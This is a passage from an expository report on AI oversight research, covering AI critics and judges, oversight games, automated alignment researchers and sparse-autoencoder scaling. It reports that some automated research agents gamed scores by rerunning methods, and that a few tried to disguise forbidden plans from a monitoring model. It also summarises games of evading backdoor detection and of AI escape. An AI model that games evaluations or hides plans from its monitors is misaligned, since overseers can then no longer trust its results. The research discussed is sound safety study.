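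A reward model's training data can matter more than its size. In *CodeScaler* (2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues judged policies by running the programs the policies wrote, so the results don't depend on a learned gold model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of reward. With ordinary software tests as the reward, its average score on four benchmarks reached 37.0. With two existing reward models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it reached only 33.2 and 29.3, and training with one of them collapsed in a longer experiment. They then built a reward model from a policy's attempts during training, labelled using verified software tests. Training with this reward model gave a score of 38.6, slightly higher than training with ordinary tests.

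Good reference answers can also make up for a small reward model. POLAR's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, which compares each answer with a reference, raised a 32-billion-parameter policy from 64.5 to 68.6 on the 20 benchmarks, and the 7-billion version raised it to 70.5. Training the policy to imitate the same references reached only 65.8, so some of the gain came from the reward model. But both POLAR and *CodeScaler* need a good reference answer or a reliable test. On tasks that have neither, the reward model has to judge quality unaided, and the experiments on such tasks rely on gold models whose own errors have not been measured.

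## Experiments with AI critics, judges and researchers

Unlike a reward model, which returns only a score, an AI critic describes faults that a person can check. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI tested whether a model's ability to explain faults keeps up with its ability to produce answers whose faults are hard to see.

### Producing, recognizing and explaining

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five language models of increasing capability to summarize one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary has flaws, and describe the flaws. Each model learned all three tasks together, so its critiques could draw on the same knowledge as its summaries.

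To compare the three abilities on one scale, the researchers measured how much each helps to choose between answers:

1. **Generation.** The model writes one answer, and people rate it.
2. **Recognition.** The model writes two answers and picks the one that it considers less likely to have flaws.
3. **Critique.** The model writes two answers and criticizes both. People judge how valid and severe each criticism is, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

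Suppose people prefer the picked answer to a random one of the two 60% of the time when the pick is based on recognition, and 56% of the time when it is based on critiques. Chance is 50%, and a perfect picker would reach 75%, because half the time the random answer is the picked one and the comparison is a tie. The generation–recognition gap is then 10 points, the generation–critique gap is 6, and the critique–recognition gap is 4. A positive critique–recognition gap means that the model can tell that some answers are bad but can't explain why, or hasn't learned to, so this knowledge is of little use to a human supervisor.

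On summaries, more capable models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed answers more often, even though those answers were harder to criticize, so critique kept up with generation. But the critique–recognition gap was positive and about the same size in all five models. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading comprehension, with no consistent trend.

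Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the favorable trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold if models were trained with reinforcement learning to produce both the answers and the critiques. The gap may also overstate how much the models left unexplained. A model might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to be worse, without having found any flaw. These models predate ChatGPT, so the measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but the method would work equally well on current models.

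The critiques also helped people find flaws. The researchers had labelers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labelers found that flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model, so even then they missed more than half of the flaws.

### A critic for code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family. To train it, they needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written:

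1. A contractor edits the code to insert a bug and describes it as if in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they ought to mention.
4. The researchers train a reward model on the rankings, and then train the critic to score well with it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but people had already caught each of those bugs once, so they are easier to catch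 than the average bug.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus produced critiques that reported more real bugs but also more false ones. The bonus works much like a misuse classifier's threshold. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

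Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. Business Today (2024) reports that a second trainer preferred these assisted critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. The contractors mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own. They contributed by filtering out false alarms, which is useful only as long as they can tell a false alarm from a real bug.

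By the study's rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to miss as few planted bugs as the critic trained for the job. This is encouraging for anyone building critics with limited resources. But critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

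Most of the programs were short and fit in one file. The researchers didn't examine bugs spread across many parts of a program, the hard case in the million-line codebase described earlier.

CriticGPT's successors address part of this limitation. In a later post about the code reviewer for its Codex coding models, OpenAI says CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can access all of a project's files, and OpenAI considers it necessary for a reviewer to run code as well as read it. With this setup, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5, and a smaller share of its reports were false alarms. Developers still face a trade-off between a reviewer that reports only certain, serious problems and one that reports every suspected problem.

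The result supports the premise that stronger models make stronger checkers. But it compares one reviewer with another, and whether reviewers keep pace also depends on how much harder it is to find bugs in newer models' code.

### Four games between overseers and opponents

Engels and colleagues, whose Elo ratings appeared in the discussion of measures, did compare guards with their opponents. They had language models play four games and plotted each side's game rating against the model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

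| Game | Overseer's task | Change in ratings as general capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Both rise, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks between answers that two AI debaters defend | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | The opponent's rises much faster | 10.0% |
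| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | The overseer's rises, the opponent's stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The success rates are calculated from the fitted ratings for a scheme in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For example, two steps with a 72% chance each would both succeed 52% of the time. The rates fall further when the final system is stronger.

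A favorable slope doesn't guarantee a high success rate. In Wargames, the overseer gains from general capability and the opponent hardly does, yet the estimated success rate is the lowest of the four. In a single contest, a 9.4% chance of winning corresponds to a deficit of about 390 points, so general capability would have to rise a lot before the overseer's better slope closed the gap.

The details of the Backdoor Code result weaken its support for the verification-lag view. Stronger opponents did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the guard than those of weaker models. Even the strongest opponents beat the weakest guards barely half the time, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% success rate for oversight. That figure presumably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the pairs of models that actually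 played.

All four games may be poor guides to real oversight. Yudkowsky argues that debaters might cooperate instead of competing. The slopes in Debate also varied with the questions, and on one set of yes-or-no questions neither side's rating changed much with capability. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and people often found them obvious. In Wargames, a third language model narrated the story and decided who won, so a player could succeed by writing a plausible escape plan that no real system could carry out. The same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, was the AI's target in 12% of the games, which suggests that the narrating model's tendencies influenced the results. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect people's preferences as well as models' capabilities.

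### Judges that share mistakes

A second AI judge adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, even if it comes from a different company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how often language models are wrong in the same way in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers started from an existing measure that corrects for this:

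similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this number equals the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for faults that two checkers both miss. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

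They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

A second experiment tested how similarity between models affects judging. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, similarity and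 marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

This suggests that excluding a model from judging its own work isn't enough, since a judge from another company may still resemble it.

The evidence that the problem grows as models improve is weaker. The correlation between errors rises with accuracy, but the number of errors falls, so two better models could still share fewer mistakes in total. The smaller judges in the experiment were more biased toward similar models than the larger judges were. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and shared errors in code review or debate could follow a different pattern.

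Differences between models can also help in training. In another of their experiments, small models labelled training data for larger ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes. If capable models become more alike, developers could lose some of this benefit.

### When people check an AI with its help

Human judges also have blind spots, and an AI helper doesn't necessarily correct them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people decided whether to accept an AI's answers on law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have earned a score of 75%.

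In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning a language model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't raise their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped them when the model was wrong.

In the second study, people had much more time: 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of follow-up questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test the answer. Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one follow-up question was likely to lead a layperson toward the truth. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without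 it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

People in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the list of questions, so the list wasn't the cause. More likely, seeing a well-argued answer first led them to give more weight to whatever supported it. A critic that shows its verdict before a person has looked at the evidence could have the same effect.

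These results seem to conflict with the benefits that Saunders and McAleese reported, but the tasks differ. A person who reads "this line lets users open files outside the folder" can go to that line and test the claim. The freelancers had to judge an entire answer in a field they didn't know, with no indication of which part might be wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy outperforms both the person and the model alone as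 long as people know things the model doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Automated alignment researchers

If critics and judges need constant rebuilding, AI might do that work too. Several groups at Anthropic have tried to automate parts of safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human involvement. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) examines whether models can help to align themselves. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

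The most detailed study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The target models were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

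Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. A separate Claude model then read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Approved methods trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

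gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

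For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

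Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than the 28 volunteers.

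The researchers also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets performed about equally well, which is better evidence about what people added than the earlier result.

The improvements also came with lower scores for following instructions. These scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. The study's check for lost capability did not detect this because a method failed only if the drop was too large to be chance, which on these small tests meant roughly 11 to 13 points.

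Another experiment more closely resembles the situation developers will face, in which today's model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This supports the shared-progress view, but the difference in capability was small and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same audit.

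### Why success needed a measurable target

The agents could improve only because each method got a score soon after training. An agent could use the score to see whether its latest change had helped, then share the result with the others. In a single test on sycophancy, agents that couldn't read one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that AI learns fastest where checks are quick and objective, would predict this kind of success.

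When the agents optimized against one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to the unseen test, so people had to supply several independent measures for each failure. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. These tests will be easy for more capable models, so people will have to build new ones. Automation therefore moves some of the human work from inventing methods to building benchmarks.

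An agent that optimizes a score may also cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and a second review confirmed them. In most cases an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance, while a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of these became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor was also a Claude model. If researcher and monitor share blind spots, as the work on similar errors suggests they might, the true rate of cheating could be higher.

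Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect progress on such failures could be slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each test took a day, then in 48 hours five agents could try only ten methods instead of about 150.

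## Experiments on sparse autoencoders and the size of the model they read

A computer can immediately score how closely a sparse autoencoder rebuilds another model's activations, and Anthropic's automated researchers needed a target of this kind. Immediate scoring has also let several groups measure how the score improves with more latents, data and compute, and how it changes when the autoencoder reads a larger model. A good score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the model.

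### How researchers train a dictionary

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a single layer of a model:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activation for each token.
2. The autoencoder's encoder multiplies the activation by a table of learned weights, which gives every latent a score.
3. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. (Older designs penalize activity instead.)
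4. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction and adds up the results.
5. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the original activation.

Researchers often divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

Collecting activations takes fairly little compute because it means running the model without training it. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it, so collecting activations for 40 billion tokens takes about 0.13% of the compute needed to train the same model on 10 trillion.

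Training the dictionary can take far more compute. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every number in the activation. If the activation has 10,000 numbers (an invented but plausible length), a dictionary with 16 million latents has 320 billion weights and covers only one layer.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, is the founding study of how this training scales. Leo Gao, who had also led OpenAI's 2022 work on reward models, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained dictionaries on the small model GPT-2, on GPT-4, and on a series of models built like GPT-4. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on activations for 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

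To see how much this dictionary missed, they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions while GPT-4 was running. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well on this measure.

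For dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, the error followed a joint law in the total number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k:

error = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

The first term is the reducible error, which falls as the dictionary grows. The second is the irreducible error, which stays the same however many latents the dictionary has. The law applies only while k is small compared with the length of the activation.

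### What it would cost to halve the error

With 32 active latents, the law becomes

error = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

This figure and those below are calculated from the published law, not measured, and assume that its logarithms are natural. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) evidently uses natural logarithms too, since they reproduce the exponent of 0.181 that it gives for 50 active latents.

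Halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many latents (2^(1/0.163)). Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens, and for autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents multiplied by tokens, so it grows roughly as n^1.65. Using 70 times the latents therefore takes about 16 times the tokens and 1,100 times the compute.

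| Latents | Reducible error | Total error | Training compute (16.8 million latents = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1/3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1/97 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1,100 |

The last step multiplies compute by 1,100 and lowers the total error from 0.30 to 0.25. Even the third row is a prediction, because Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary until it stopped improving.

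The last step could take more compute than estimated. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing more slowly than the number of latents forever, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents, halving the reducible error would take about 5,000 times the compute.

The target is easier to reach when more latents can be active. With 256 active latents, the exponent is 0.25, so halving the reducible error takes 16 times as many latents and about 97 times the compute. But interpreting a single token then means considering 256 active latents instead of 32, and Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations based on word patterns fit the latents less well as the number of active latents increased.

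### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 series and found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether dictionaries keep pace with model size, but it is published as a set of curves, without a formula for how many latents a model of a given size requires.

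More recently, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained dictionaries with 32,000 latents on a middle layer of three Qwen3 models. The dictionary for the model with 1.7 billion parameters explained 79.6% of the variation in activations, but the one for the model with 8 billion explained only 74.3%.

In another model, Llama-3.1 8B, the share explained rose by only 3.9 points when the number of latents went from 32,000 to 128,000. If dictionaries for Qwen3 improve at a similar rate, closing the gap between the two Qwen3 models would require more than four times as many latents for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 1.7-billion one. The larger model has about 4.7 times as many parameters, so latents may have to grow about as fast as parameters, or faster. This is a very rough estimate from one layer in each model.

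Still, it is enough for a trial calculation of b, the exponent that relates a tool's compute to that of the system it guards. This requires assuming that latents grow in proportion to the subject model's parameters, that its training compute grows as the square of its parameters, and that its activation length and number of layers each grow as the cube root of its parameters. Under the n^1.65 law, b is then about 0.99 for a dictionary on one layer and about 1.16 for a dictionary on every layer. A single-layer dictionary would take a nearly constant share of the model's training compute, while the share for a full set would rise by about 44% with each tenfold increase in that compute.

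These inputs are uncertain enough that either value of b could fall on the other side of 1. Published counts of the latents needed for a fixed error on five or six sizes of one model family would help a great deal.

### Latents that never activate

Some of the latents that developers train end up doing nothing. Researchers call a latent dead if it doesn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

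At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. As in OpenAI's study, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. But the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size:

| Latents trained | Share dead | Live latents (calculated) |
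|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A 32-fold increase in size therefore produced only about 11 times as many working latents.

Dead latents turned out to be largely an engineering problem. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died when the researchers took no precautions. Two changes brought this down to 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. The researchers initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they added a second training objective that trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. The second change added only about 10% to the computation. OpenAI's dictionary therefore had more live latents than Anthropic's largest, even though it had half as many latents in total.

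The definition of a dead latent also matters for safety work, because a latent for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries to get their own latents.

### Error that more latents may not remove

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected an irreducible error, but including one made their law fit much better. With 32 active latents, this error is about 0.20, or a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a different formula to Llama-3.1 8B, also with 32 active latents. In their formula, the variation explained levels off at 76%, leaving 24% unexplained however large the dictionary and training set become. Both limits are extrapolations, but they are fairly similar even though the two studies used different models and formulas.

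One possible cause is random noise in the activations, which no dictionary could compress and nobody needs to interpret. Zaher and colleagues propose another, the shape of the activations. A few latents added together can describe only a flat region, so if a layer's activations lie on a curved surface, the dictionary has to cover it with flat pieces. Smaller pieces fit better, but it takes many more of them, and with only a few latents active at a time some error remains.

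They tested this on 844 dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The rate at which larger dictionaries reduced the error varied considerably from layer to layer. In the larger model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of that variation. Curvature and the number of independent directions in which the activations vary also predicted the rate in layers left out of the fit, and were better predictors than a layer's depth.

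In real models these two properties tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers also built 150 artificial data sets in which they could change each property separately. The number of independent directions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary, and the dictionaries rebuilt perfectly flat data almost without error.

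The evidence for a permanent floor on the error is weaker in real models. Only six of the 68 layers had dictionaries of enough different sizes to fit a floor, and Zaher and colleagues call the result suggestive. They don't claim that the error would persist with an unlimited number of latents.

Their layer-by-layer comparison suggests that the GPT-4 figures overstate how much larger dictionaries would help at other layers. In both Gemma models, the exponent was lowest around the middle of the network and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, which is where OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionaries. Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because it expected to find interesting, abstract concepts there. The layers that researchers most want to read may therefore be among those where larger dictionaries help least. The number of latents needed is very sensitive to the exponent.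 If it were 0.10 instead of 0.163, halving the reducible error would take about 1,000 times as many latents, rather than 71 times as many.

### Cheaper ways to train

Step 2 of the training procedure limits how much faster the computation can get, because the encoder has to score every latent to find the 32 highest, which become the active ones. OpenAI wrote software that then skips the millions of other latents in nearly every later calculation.

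Switch autoencoders avoid most of that scoring. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024), a small network called a router sends each activation to one of several smaller dictionaries, and only the latents in that dictionary get scores. In tests mainly on GPT-2 small, the design often reached the same error with about a tenth of the compute.

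The drawback is that several of the smaller dictionaries may each need their own latent for the same concept. About 5% to 10% of latents in the Switch design were near-copies of others, and the design needed more latents in total to match an ordinary dictionary trained until it stopped improving. That gap narrowed in larger dictionaries. The design also worked less well on some parts of the model than on others.

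A tenfold saving is useful, but the small exponent of 0.163 limits how much it reduces error. If the saving carried over to GPT-4, the same budget would train a dictionary equivalent to an ordinary one with about four times as many latents. By the earlier law, this would lower the reducible error by about 20%. Each invention provides such a saving only once, while the subject models keep growing.

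Storage can also limit training. Researchers often save activations to disk so that they can train many dictionaries without rerunning the subject model, and this can take several terabytes. Koriagin and colleagues found that, up to a point, a dictionary could learn as much from several passes over a smaller set of activations. With a total training budget of 1.28 billion activations, a dictionary with 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best result using only 20 million distinct activations, a 64-fold reduction in storage.

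Reusing activations saved less storage for larger dictionaries, because the number of different activations they needed grew roughly in proportion to their number of latents. A dictionary with 128,000 latents needed 160 to 320 million, so reuse cut storage by a factor of 4 to 8. If the same trend held up to 16 million latents, far beyond the sizes tested, a dictionary would need 20 to 41 billion. OpenAI trained on 40 billion, so reuse would have saved at most half the storage.

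Developers can also reuse a dictionary when they train a model further. For the chat versions of its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind took the dictionaries for the base models and trained them a little more on the chat versions' answers. This reduces the time needed to get working dictionaries after further training, but a newly trained base model still needs a new set.

### The scale of Gemma Scope 2

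Google DeepMind has published the largest record of the resources needed to train sparse autoencoders on every layer of a model. For the first release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), it trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of two models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. This took about 15% as much compute as training the larger model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

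Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters to produce it. The five models have a combined 44 billion parameters or so, which means the tools for reading them have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models.

Between the two releases, storage grew about fivefold while the largest model grew threefold. We can't calculate b from these figures, because the second release contains more kinds of tool than the first. The storage totals also overstate what one user needs, since many of the dictionaries cover the same layer with different settings.

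McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer of every model. The largest dictionaries, with about 1 million latents, cover only four layers in each model. These sizes are the same for the 270-million-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter model, which is 100 times as large. Because larger models need more latents to reach the same error, the dictionaries for the largest model probably leave out more than those for the smaller ones.

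The release also contains tools that follow a computation across layers, which a dictionary for a single layer can't do. Cross-layer transcoders, the most complete of these, learn to reproduce what the network's layers compute, and each latent can contribute to the output of several layers. In a straightforward implementation, their compute and parameters both grow with the square of the number of layers. The team found a way to make compute grow only in proportion to the number of layers, but had to spread the parameters over many processors. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, it provided a simpler tool that combines four layers.

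### Why a low error isn't the same as understanding

A dictionary can reconstruct activations with very low error and still explain nothing about them. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each, without identifying any patterns the activations share.

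Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, and most of OpenAI's other measures of quality did improve with size. Changing a latent can also change the model's behavior in the expected way. For example, GPT-2 swore much less when the researchers forced its profanity latent to negative values. These are better reasons to trust a dictionary than its error, though they apply only to the latents that somebody has checked.

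Labels can also be too broad. One feature that OpenAI examined responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case in which the feature activates, so it scores well on a test that counts only those cases, but it wrongly predicts that the feature will activate on every other "stop". Gao and colleagues say such errors get worse as dictionaries grow, because the features become more specific. The method they considered for testing labels, which used GPT-4 to predict each activation, was also extremely expensive to run on text where the feature should be inactive.

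Larger training sets don't necessarily help with this either. In experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, adding more varied activations lowered the error at first but hardly changed how well small groups of latents could classify text. At two of the three dictionary sizes they tested this way, it also increased feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Someone monitoring a "deception" latent might then miss a form of deception that has its own latent.

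Even when a latent is labeled correctly, its activation may not mean that the model is behaving as the label suggests. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warn that representing the concept of lying is different from lying. For example, a deception latent could activate because the model is summarizing a spy novel.

For known dangers, a dictionary should also be compared with activation probes, which learn one concept directly from labeled examples. OpenAI made only a limited comparison. For each of 61 classification tasks, the researchers found the single latent that did best, and these latents outperformed the best single numbers in the raw activation. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers at once, so this was a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show which tool would catch more misuse.

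McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of dictionaries is expensive compared with probing. Model size also seems to affect the two tools in opposite ways. Probes on larger models made fewer errors and needed fewer labels in Wu and Wei's experiment, while a dictionary of a given size explains less of a larger model. Google DeepMind has trained more of these dictionaries for public use than anyone else, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given less priority to fundamental research on such tools. The team still hopes that other researchers will find the release useful.

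Dictionaries have an advantage over probes because they may contain latents that nobody was looking for. A developer can train a probe only for a concept that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. But an unforeseen danger is likely to be rare in the training text, and rare concepts need the largest dictionaries.

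## Case studies of the labor of interpreting a large model

A trained dictionary is a long list of unlabeled directions. Before it can help anyone judge whether a model is safe, an analyst has to find out what the latents respond to and how the model uses them to produce an answer. People have done most of this work so far, and more compute doesn't give them more time to do it.

### What an analyst does

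Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, demonstrate the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there by way of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer. To find out, an analyst goes through five steps:

1. A program runs the prompt through the model with a cross-layer transcoder and draws an attribution graph. The nodes are mostly active latents, and the arrows show how much each one contributes to later latents and to the next token.
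2. The program prunes the graph by removing nodes and arrows that hardly affect the answer.
3. The analyst reads passages that activate each remaining latent and labels it.
4. The analyst groups latents that play the same role, such as several that respond to Texas.
5. The analyst suppresses or activates a group in the real model and checks whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

"Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with "capital" latents to promote "Austin". A more direct path also contributed. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

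Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, report that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behavior, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows to read.

The total labor is roughly

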